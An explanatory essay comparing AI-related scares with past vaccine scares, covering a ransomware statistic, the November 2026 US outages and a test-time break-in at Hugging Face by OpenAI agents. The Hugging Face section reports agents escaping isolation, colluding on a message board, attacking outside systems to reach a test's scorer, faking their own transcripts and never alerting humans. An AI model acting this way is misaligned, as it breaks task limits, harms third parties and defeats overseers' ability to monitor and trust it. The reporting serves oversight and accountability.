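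Academic researchers, who have less commercial interest in the answer, have studied what criminals write to one another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined a range of underground sources and called the reality of criminal AI use "prosaic". It found that criminals were using AI in some existing large-scale, low-profit schemes, but that AI had not widely enabled unskilled people to do skilled work. Coding with AI had become common in the underground by 2026, but only people who already had the skills did it effectively.

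*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied a fraud community on Dread, an underground forum. Members often mentioned AI when discussing tools and abilities, and they treated it as routine. But in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud, AI featured in only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events. This evidence is indirect, because fraud is not ransomware and people don't post everything they do. Still, it shows how misleading it would be to infer that AI carries out a group's crimes because the group is interested in AI. The 80.83% figure is based on that inference.

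In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, Coker (2026) reports that Bob McArdle, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, expects AI to make ransomware more dangerous and more profitable within a year. The forecast comes from a company that sells security, but AI systems have improved enough since 2024 to make it plausible. The "stagnant" years in the headline are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was already driving 80% of attacks in 2024.

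Even a small share of attacks would matter. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 2,279 reported ransomware victims in the second quarter of 2026. If 5% of those attacks succeeded only because of AI, more than 100 organisations would have lost files or money because of it in three months.

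## The American technology outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several of the largest computer systems in the United States failed one after another, and many people blamed AI before anyone had published a cause. This suspicion arose mainly because the failures came so close together. Unlike the ransomware figure, it was not based on a study.

### Six days of failures

Microsoft's email and office services failed first. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November, late morning in New York, and ended almost a day later. Some British hospitals had to reschedule procedures.

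On Friday afternoon, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to control long-distance air traffic. The government stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them a direct result of the halt (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

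On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed bank transactions, and United Airlines briefly held its departures. On Tuesday, Apple's App Store and Apple Pay went down, as did an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that people online started blaming AI agents almost immediately. On Monday evening, before the Apple and NSA outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin discussed the failures on Fox News. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that he said cybersecurity officials had told him the events were unrelated. He then quoted a man he would not name, but described as "very smart with tech", as saying "I believe it's the SI". "SI" is the Trump administration's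 term for AI.

This was a second-hand opinion from an unidentified man, with no evidence, and it wasn't clear what he thought AI had done. Mullin himself suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. The next day, Fortune ran a headline saying the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

Other officials were by then saying the opposite. On Tuesday the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government had "zero evidence" that the events were connected. Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. These denials also came early. The Apple and NSA outages had happened that same day, so nobody could have investigated them thoroughly.

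The suspicion had some basis. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so people knew that AI agents could attack a company's computers without being told to.

### A record week in an ordinary month

Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about apps and online services, provides something close to a background rate. It received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days ending on 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But Walker also reports only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

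Both figures come from the same company and describe the same outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) gives figures that run one day later and include Apple's outage. Downdetector defines a large outage as more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day.

| Period | What Downdetector counted | Number | Typical number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | US services with problems | 67 | 16 | 4.2 |
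| 7 days to 17 November | US problem reports | 6.4 million | 1.6 million | 4 |
| 7 days to 17 November | Large outages | 4 | Just over 1 | About 3.5 |
| 30 days to 16 November | Major outages | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The last column is an observed-to-expected ratio, which ranges from well above 1 to well below 1 depending on the period chosen. A week that starts just before Microsoft's failure and ends with Apple's includes all the outages, while a 30-day period also includes the quiet second half of October. Moving the end of the 30-day period by one day also matters, because Gioino found the count "typical" once it included Apple's outage.

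Neither period is wrong, but people chose the week because of what had happened in it. Five large outages in 30 days is about 1.2 a week. If outages occurred independently at that rate, any particular week would have about a 3% chance of four or more. But a year has 52 weeks, so about four years in five would contain at least one such week by chance, and a single one is not strong evidence of a common cause. In the year before November 2026, Christmas week and a week in June each had more than four, so large outages seem to cluster somewhat more than this calculation predicts.

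Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which runs Downdetector, told Gioino that the week looked like "a bit of a coincidence". He said outages in the company's American and British data had been falling since about 2022, leaving out the pandemic years.

The count offers limited reassurance because it gives the longest ground stop in 25 years the same weight as an App Store disruption. It also can't show what caused the outages, since AI could be behind all of them in an average month or none of them in a terrible one.

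Sellers (2026), in the blog post *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, reached a much more alarming result. He listed eight or nine significant outages at nationally important institutions between 12 and 17 November, and no more than two in any of the earlier six-day periods he listed from the previous 90 days. He sensibly counted each underlying fault once, however many services it affected, and applied the same rules to both periods. But he chose the six days after seeing the outages, and "nationally important" was loose enough to include a sign-in problem on Marriott's hotel website. Reporters were also looking for outages everywhere by mid-November. A similar problem in September would probably have gone unreported, so his search would have missed it.

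### Reports are not outages

The record number of reports mostly reflects how many people use Outlook. About 3.9 million of the 6.4 million American reports concerned Microsoft. Chase's outage drew about 90,000 and Apple's about 81,000, together less than 3% of the total. Without the Microsoft reports, the week would have had about 2.5 million, which is above the usual 1.6 million but would not have set a record.

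People also reported problems with services that were working. During Microsoft's outage, complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, thinks this was probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own provider. Someone relying only on the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that Gmail had failed too.

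Publicity can have a similar effect, as it does in VAERS. Someone who has read about bank outages may report a slow connection at home as a fault at the bank, and a headline about Downdetector sends more people to the site. This stimulated reporting could well have added to the totals on Monday and Tuesday, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. It can't explain the first surge, because reports about Microsoft peaked at about 14,000 a minute within an hour of starting to climb, before most people could have read about the problem.

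### The explanations

Microsoft has given the fullest account. In its final report, dated 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that direct traffic to its email service. The servers stopped responding under heavy load when three ordinary things coincided: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, engineers had moved traffic from Teams (the company's meeting software) onto the same machines, and North American demand was at its peak. In its preliminary review, Microsoft had dated the defect to July and found that more than 80% of the servers failed at the worst point. The company also said that the outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

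Everyone agrees roughly where the fault behind the ground stop occurred, but not on who was responsible. The FAA said about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded its network. It traced them to two sites, including a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a router. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites.

On 30 November, L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker had already said that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). AP's *FAA leader explains how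 faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the fibre line was also flawed. Chappell (2026) reports in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* that the contractor had been trying to fix a network problem.

In the most recent official account, on 2 December, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that a configuration error in El Dorado and poor monitoring of the network had both contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Investigators had recreated the El Dorado failure by 17 November, which is better evidence than any of the statements. Router errors caused similar trouble long before AI agents existed. In 2009, a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, set up a router wrongly and delayed 820 flights.

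The other three organisations have disclosed much less. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug affecting its internal hardware, Apple cited an internal update, and the NSA cited a failure "during scheduled routine maintenance". None of them is known to have published a detailed report by early December.

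### Repairs for flaws that AI had found

A further explanation for the NSA's outage does involve AI. In October the authorities had issued an urgent alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outage happened because patching these flaws had left some systems unable to restart properly.

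The evidence about the banks is weaker. The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed repairs of AI-found flaws caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the story came from three unnamed people and that Stanciuc's publication had not verified it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the "banking outages". That link is compatible with Chase's statement, since a patch can introduce a bug. But Warner's office may have heard it from the Sun's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

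Engineers were under pressure. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Failures may increase even without haste. If each fix is as risky as before and organisations install eight times as many, they should expect more outages.

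Downdetector's figures are weak evidence against this as a general explanation. If patching were now a common cause of large outages, October should have had many of them, but it was quiet. However, organisations may install patches weeks after an alert, and a failure on an internal network like the NSA's would never appear on a public website. A better test would compare the failure rate of systems patched in a hurry with that of similar systems patched on the usual schedule. Companies have the records to do this, but none is known to have published the comparison.

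### Three claims under one headline

"AI caused the outages" can mean that AI attacked the systems, that AI wrote the code that failed, or that people broke the systems while repairing flaws that AI had found. Headlines did not distinguish between these meanings. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, attributes "the Massive Outages" to AI, but the article describes hasty patching, and only some of the outages had any reported link to that patching.

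| Outage | AI attacked the system | AI wrote the faulty code | Hasty repair of AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Strong evidence against | Company denies it | No evidence |
| FAA | Strong evidence against | No evidence; the fault was in a router installation | Evidence against; the work replaced old wiring |
| JPMorgan Chase | Company denies it | Unknown | Some evidence, from unnamed sources and a senator's office |
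| Apple | Company denies it | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA | Government denies it | Unknown | Fairly good evidence, from a named official |

The claim of an attack rests almost entirely on Mullin's anonymous acquaintance. A company might hide an attack, so a denial alone is only modest evidence that none happened. But Microsoft and the FAA have also described how their systems failed, in enough detail for engineers and senators to challenge their accounts. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, as an unnamed source told Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but that was a separate incident and nobody has publicly tied it to AI.

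The second claim, about faulty code, is mostly untested. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind decades old, with "nothing to do with writing code". She may well be right, but Chase and Apple have not said who or what wrote the software that failed. Even learning that AI wrote it would prove little, because if AI writes half of a company's code, it will have written about half of the code that fails, even if its work is as reliable as the engineers'. Testing the claim would require comparing how often AI-written and human-written changes fail.

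The third claim is the best supported, though only for the NSA and perhaps the banks. It makes AI an indirect cause. Without the discovery there would have been no rush to patch, but people decided how fast to patch and how much to test.

Each claim would also call for a different response. An attack would call for better defences, faulty AI code for stricter review, and hasty patching for a slower pace. But patching slowly is risky too. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix, so publishing a patch can put everyone who has not yet installed it in more danger.

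## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The claim that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 was more alarming than most claims about the November outages, but records at Hugging Face and OpenAI confirmed it within five days of the first announcement.

### An attack during a test

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the open internet or to one another. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with protections that were missing in the test.

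The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models. The agents also used four accounts on four other services.

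### Matching the two companies' logs

Hugging Face reported the break-in first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a freely downloadable Chinese model.

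In its disclosure, Hugging Face was open about what it didn't know, including which model was behind the attack. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable one without any, but both guesses were wrong. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified. All the evidence at that point came from the victim, and a sceptic could reasonably have wondered whether a human hacker was directing the agents.

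OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in its research systems led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

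This match between separately collected records is much better evidence than either company's word. It also removes the need for a comparison group, just as a detective who finds stolen keys in a suspect's bag doesn't need to know the local burglary rate. PF4 antibodies were useful in the AstraZeneca cases for a similar reason.

OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The rest came out over several weeks:

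| Date | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a test | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The agents had also used accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the attack | OpenAI |

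### What OpenAI's first statement left out

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The August report shows that the alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, and that staff saw no connection with Hugging Face when it went off. A reader could easily take the July sentence to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in until after Hugging Face had contained it.

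OpenAI labeled its July findings preliminary, and it is better to publish an incomplete statement after one day than to wait six weeks for a complete one. But outsiders had little to check the findings against. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post.

### What METR could see

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

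OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say they marked every important removal they knew of. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

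The investigators checked whether their data were complete in a way that is a good model for other investigations. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent wrote and did. OpenAI's staff had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them something like a case series. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board where the agents communicated and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

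OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because they came from ExploitGym runs in the relevant week and mentioned the message board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, so the true share among all messages is probably at least 95%. The extra data also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

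They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this test, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most about 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000, and a smaller share if there were more. The share was much higher among agents that had been in contact with the others. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The 700 cases were not independent, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and they were passing each other requests.

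### Inferring a motive

In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' chains of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts, and reached a somewhat different conclusion.

They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason it found. An agent could have several:

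| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two are almost equally common, so these counts alone don't show which mattered more. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The circumstances also suggest that the scoring program mattered more. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, so they had little need to steal them. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that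 had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced them, had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it was often biased toward the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. They could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere. But three people could not have read all the transcripts themselves in six days, since there were over a thousand and many were millions of words or word fragments long.

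Agents had faked entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, whereas patients don't normally tamper with hospital records. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more sophisticated fake would be hard to spot. This is partly why Hugging Face's separate records are valuable.

The investigators' agreed scope did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone.

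### Human failure and harmful behaviour

In September, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) gave the opposing view. The headline uses "alleges", but the one-line summary says the report "reveals" the incident "was human error, not a rogue AI attack".

Plenty of evidence points to human error, much of it in OpenAI's own report. In late May, one of its teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says its current monitoring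 would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible but is the company's own assessment.

The test was also badly suited to the purpose. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires, which left many agents with tasks they could complete only by cheating.

The agents went beyond their instructions, which allowed them to use one specified flaw in one target program. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, so taking part was not inevitable.

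The break-in happened only because the isolation was weak and the agents went beyond the limits of their task. OpenAI should fix both problems. A model with the same training may do the same thing wherever it next finds a gap, and strong isolation is still needed to stop the model if better training fails. The distinction between the two failures matters much less for blame, since people at OpenAI both trained the model and ran the test.

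California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, blames both OpenAI's security and the behaviour of its models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also accuses OpenAI of developing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The warnings in May and June give considerable support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, though some misconduct was easier to foresee than this particular attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

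According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. No court has tested the figures. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, The Decoder reports.

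### The Medicare breach

Hugging Face could confirm OpenAI's account quickly because it had noticed the break-in itself and still had fresh logs. Australia's government was in a much weaker position when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

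He may well be right about the effects, but a three-month delay makes that harder to check. Organisations often delete detailed access logs after weeks or months, and they may replace the affected systems. A later investigation therefore has to depend more on records held by the company whose agent caused the breach.

The delay also made OpenAI's other statements harder to judge. On 28 July, the company wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. The Medicare breach had already happened. It may have been minor enough for the statement to be true, but the Australian officials who could have questioned the statement did not yet know about the breach.

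## What the cases share and where AI differs from a vaccine

Of the ten cases, only the whooping cough and MMR scares went through all five steps of the scare sequence.

| Case | Cases with no comparison group | Announced before testing | Spread widely | Controlled studies found no harm | Belief persisted | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough vaccine, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after conflicting early results | Yes | Refuted for lasting brain damage, as far as studies can tell |
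| MMR, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuted |
| RotaShield, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they found harm | Does not apply | Confirmed |
| AstraZeneca, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they found harm | Does not apply | Confirmed |
| Chatbots and psychosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | None done | Too early | Open |
| Chatbots and suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | None done | Too early | Open |
| ChatGPT and the brain | No, a small experiment | Yes | Yes | No independent test | Too early | Partly right on recall, open on lasting harm |
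| AI in 80% of ransomware attacks | No, a count of criminal groups | Yes | Yes | None done | Unclear | Figure unfounded, true share open |
| AI and the November outages | Yes, a cluster of failures | Yes | Yes | None done | Too early | Partly right on rushed repairs, no evidence of an attack |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No, one break-in | Partly, with the culprit unknown | Yes | Not needed, because two companies' logs matched | Does not apply | Confirmed |

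The two true vaccine alarms began the same way as the two false ones. The claims about psychosis and suicide have stopped at the third step because controlled studies are lacking. The brain and ransomware claims fit the sequence less well because both started as research papers, and the Hugging Face break-in hardly fits. The table lists well-known examples rather than a random sample, so it can't show what share of alarms turn out to be false.

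### Press releases and false balance

In several of these cases, the claim was stated more strongly by the time it reached the public. Danish case notes "compatible with" harm became a claim that chatbots pose a risk to patients, and gangs' supposed use of AI was described as AI-powered attacks.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines where this happens. It compares 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. Among the releases about correlational research, a third made a stronger causal claim than the article. News stories overstated the cause 81% of the time when the release had done so, and 18% of the time when it hadn't.

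Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with releases from 2014 and 2015 and got almost the same figures for causal claims, 82% and 16%. An earlier finding about exaggerated health advice was not replicated, as news stories exaggerated advice at least as often when the press release had not.

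Both studies are correlational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories based on those releases and 52% of stories based on the others. For the stories' main claims, the difference was smaller (62% and 60%) and not statistically significant.

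The trial was a weak test, because press offices turned down 24 of the 59 suggested rewordings and many of the other releases were already cautious. Sorting the releases by their final wording gives a much bigger gap in headlines, 60% against 32%, but loses the benefit of randomisation. Careful wording did not reduce coverage, which is reassuring for universities: 55% of releases in each group made the news. But better press releases would not have prevented the trouble with the ransomware and brain studies, because the overstatement was already in the papers.

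Journalists can also mislead by giving a weak claim and a strong one equal weight. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read different articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines are safe and less inclined to vaccinate their future children. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) found in an experiment with 327 people that balanced articles made readers more likely to think experts were divided.

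Telling readers how many experts take each side does not fully correct false balance. In the experiments reported in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), all participants saw a complete count of the experts' opinions, but those who also read comments from one expert on each side were worse at telling strong agreement from weak. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. Having five scientific advocates face one opponent, instead of three facing three, made no detectable difference. Warning viewers about false balance before the debate did help, at least with a mostly student audience.

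*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence on that painkiller and autism, finds that the same false balance persisted in coverage of the American president's September 2025 warnings about the drug.

Quoting both sides of a dispute creates false balance only when the evidence strongly favors one side, as it did for MMR within a few years of the scare. Østergaard and Torous disagree about chatbots and psychosis because no decisive studies exist, so a reporter who quotes both describes the situation accurately.

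### Stories and the people who collect them

Betsch, Haase and colleagues (*The narrative bias revisited*, 2015) told 277 German students about a vaccine for an invented disease and gave them a statistic putting the chance of an adverse event at either 5% or 40%. The students then read 20 posts from supposed vaccine recipients, of which either one or eight described an adverse event. When asked for the probability of an adverse event as a percentage, the students mostly followed the statistic, which had about five times as much effect as the posts. When asked how risky the vaccine was, they gave more weight to the posts (a standardised effect of 0.43, against 0.29 for the statistic). Their feeling of risk also predicted whether they would want the vaccine better than their probability estimates did.

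People can therefore know the right number and still act on the stories. An earlier experiment, *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks* (Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues, 2011), found that whether two or four posts out of ten described an adverse event influenced readers more than whether the stated risk was 20% or 40%. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes influenced people more than statistics when the subject was frightening, medical or personal, while statistics had more influence when less was at stake.

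Some evidence, however, suggests that stories are not especially persuasive. *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* describes two experiments in which the same vaccine information was no more persuasive as a story than as plain exposition. The review *Vaccine communication* cites a meta-analysis in which health stories had a small effect overall and printed ones had none.

These results are compatible if people respond mainly to the cases and not to the storytelling. In the 2015 study's second experiment, adding more reports of adverse events made no difference as long as their share of the posts stayed the same. The participants seem to have treated the posts as a sample and judged the risk from it. That is sensible if the sample is fair. But the Human Line Project's nearly 300 cases all involve people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. A reader who treats those people as typical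 chatbot users will greatly overestimate the risk, even if someone describes the cases drily.

Campaign groups and lawyers produce many such collections. The evidence about campaign groups' influence is historical, because nobody can randomly assign them to some scares and not others. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, specialist science reporters were initially unimpressed by Wakefield's claim, so anti-vaccine activists took it to other journalists as a human interest story. People who were not science journalists went on to write more than 80% of the MMR coverage. Parents of children with disabilities had organised in the same way over the whooping cough vaccine. Reporters now learn of most of the chatbot deaths through lawsuits.

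None of this means the groups' members are dishonest, and researchers would know less without the groups. The Human Line Project, for example, helped supply the chat logs for the most detailed studies of delusional conversations.

### What corrections can do

The British government moved quickly to reassure parents about MMR, according to *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, but uptake still fell as low as 58% in some areas.

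An American experiment suggests one reason. In 2011 Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, randomly assigned 1,759 parents to read one of four messages about MMR or an unrelated text. The CDC's explanation that MMR does not cause autism reduced the share of parents who agreed that vaccines cause autism. But among the third of parents with the least favourable view of vaccines, an estimated 45% of those who read the correction said they were "very likely" to give MMR to a future child, compared with 70% of those who read the unrelated text. Nyhan's team suspect that these parents defended their position by thinking of other objections. The result is based on the stated intentions of only about 120 of these parents per message, so it is weak grounds for giving up on corrections.

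*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports and concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, showed that this result came from averaging the belief that corrections removed with the belief that remained. Suppose belief in a false claim rises from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale when people first hear it, then falls to 40 after a correction. The correction removed 20 points of the increase and left the other 20. The meta-analysis would count the first as +20 and the second as −20, for an average of zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight he failed to lose.

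Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defend their method as a way of measuring whether a correction has more effect than the falsehood. But they estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who has seen a correction believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who haven't. Simmons warns against taking any such average literally because the studies differ so much. It is safer to conclude that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they explain in detail what was wrong. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, supports this conclusion. In its note about its ransomware article, MIT Sloan removed the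 80% figure without explaining in detail what was wrong with it.

The autism claim has left more people unsure than convinced. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May. Two-thirds had heard that MMR had been proven to cause autism, but fewer than one in ten said this was definitely true. At least half answered "probably true" or "probably false". That uncertainty may still affect children. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines, 57% thought the claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up with the schedule. Some of the parents who skipped or delayed vaccines may have come to believe the claim only afterwards.

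### Where AI differs

A new vaccine normally reaches the public only after randomised trials, whereas most AI products have never been through such a trial. If none of the 20,000 people given a vaccine in a trial develops a particular illness, the true risk over the trial period is probably below about 1 in 6,700 (3 ÷ 20,000, a standard approximation). Anyone who later claims that the vaccine often causes that illness has to explain why no cases appeared in the trial. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, nobody had established an upper limit of this kind on the risk of psychosis.

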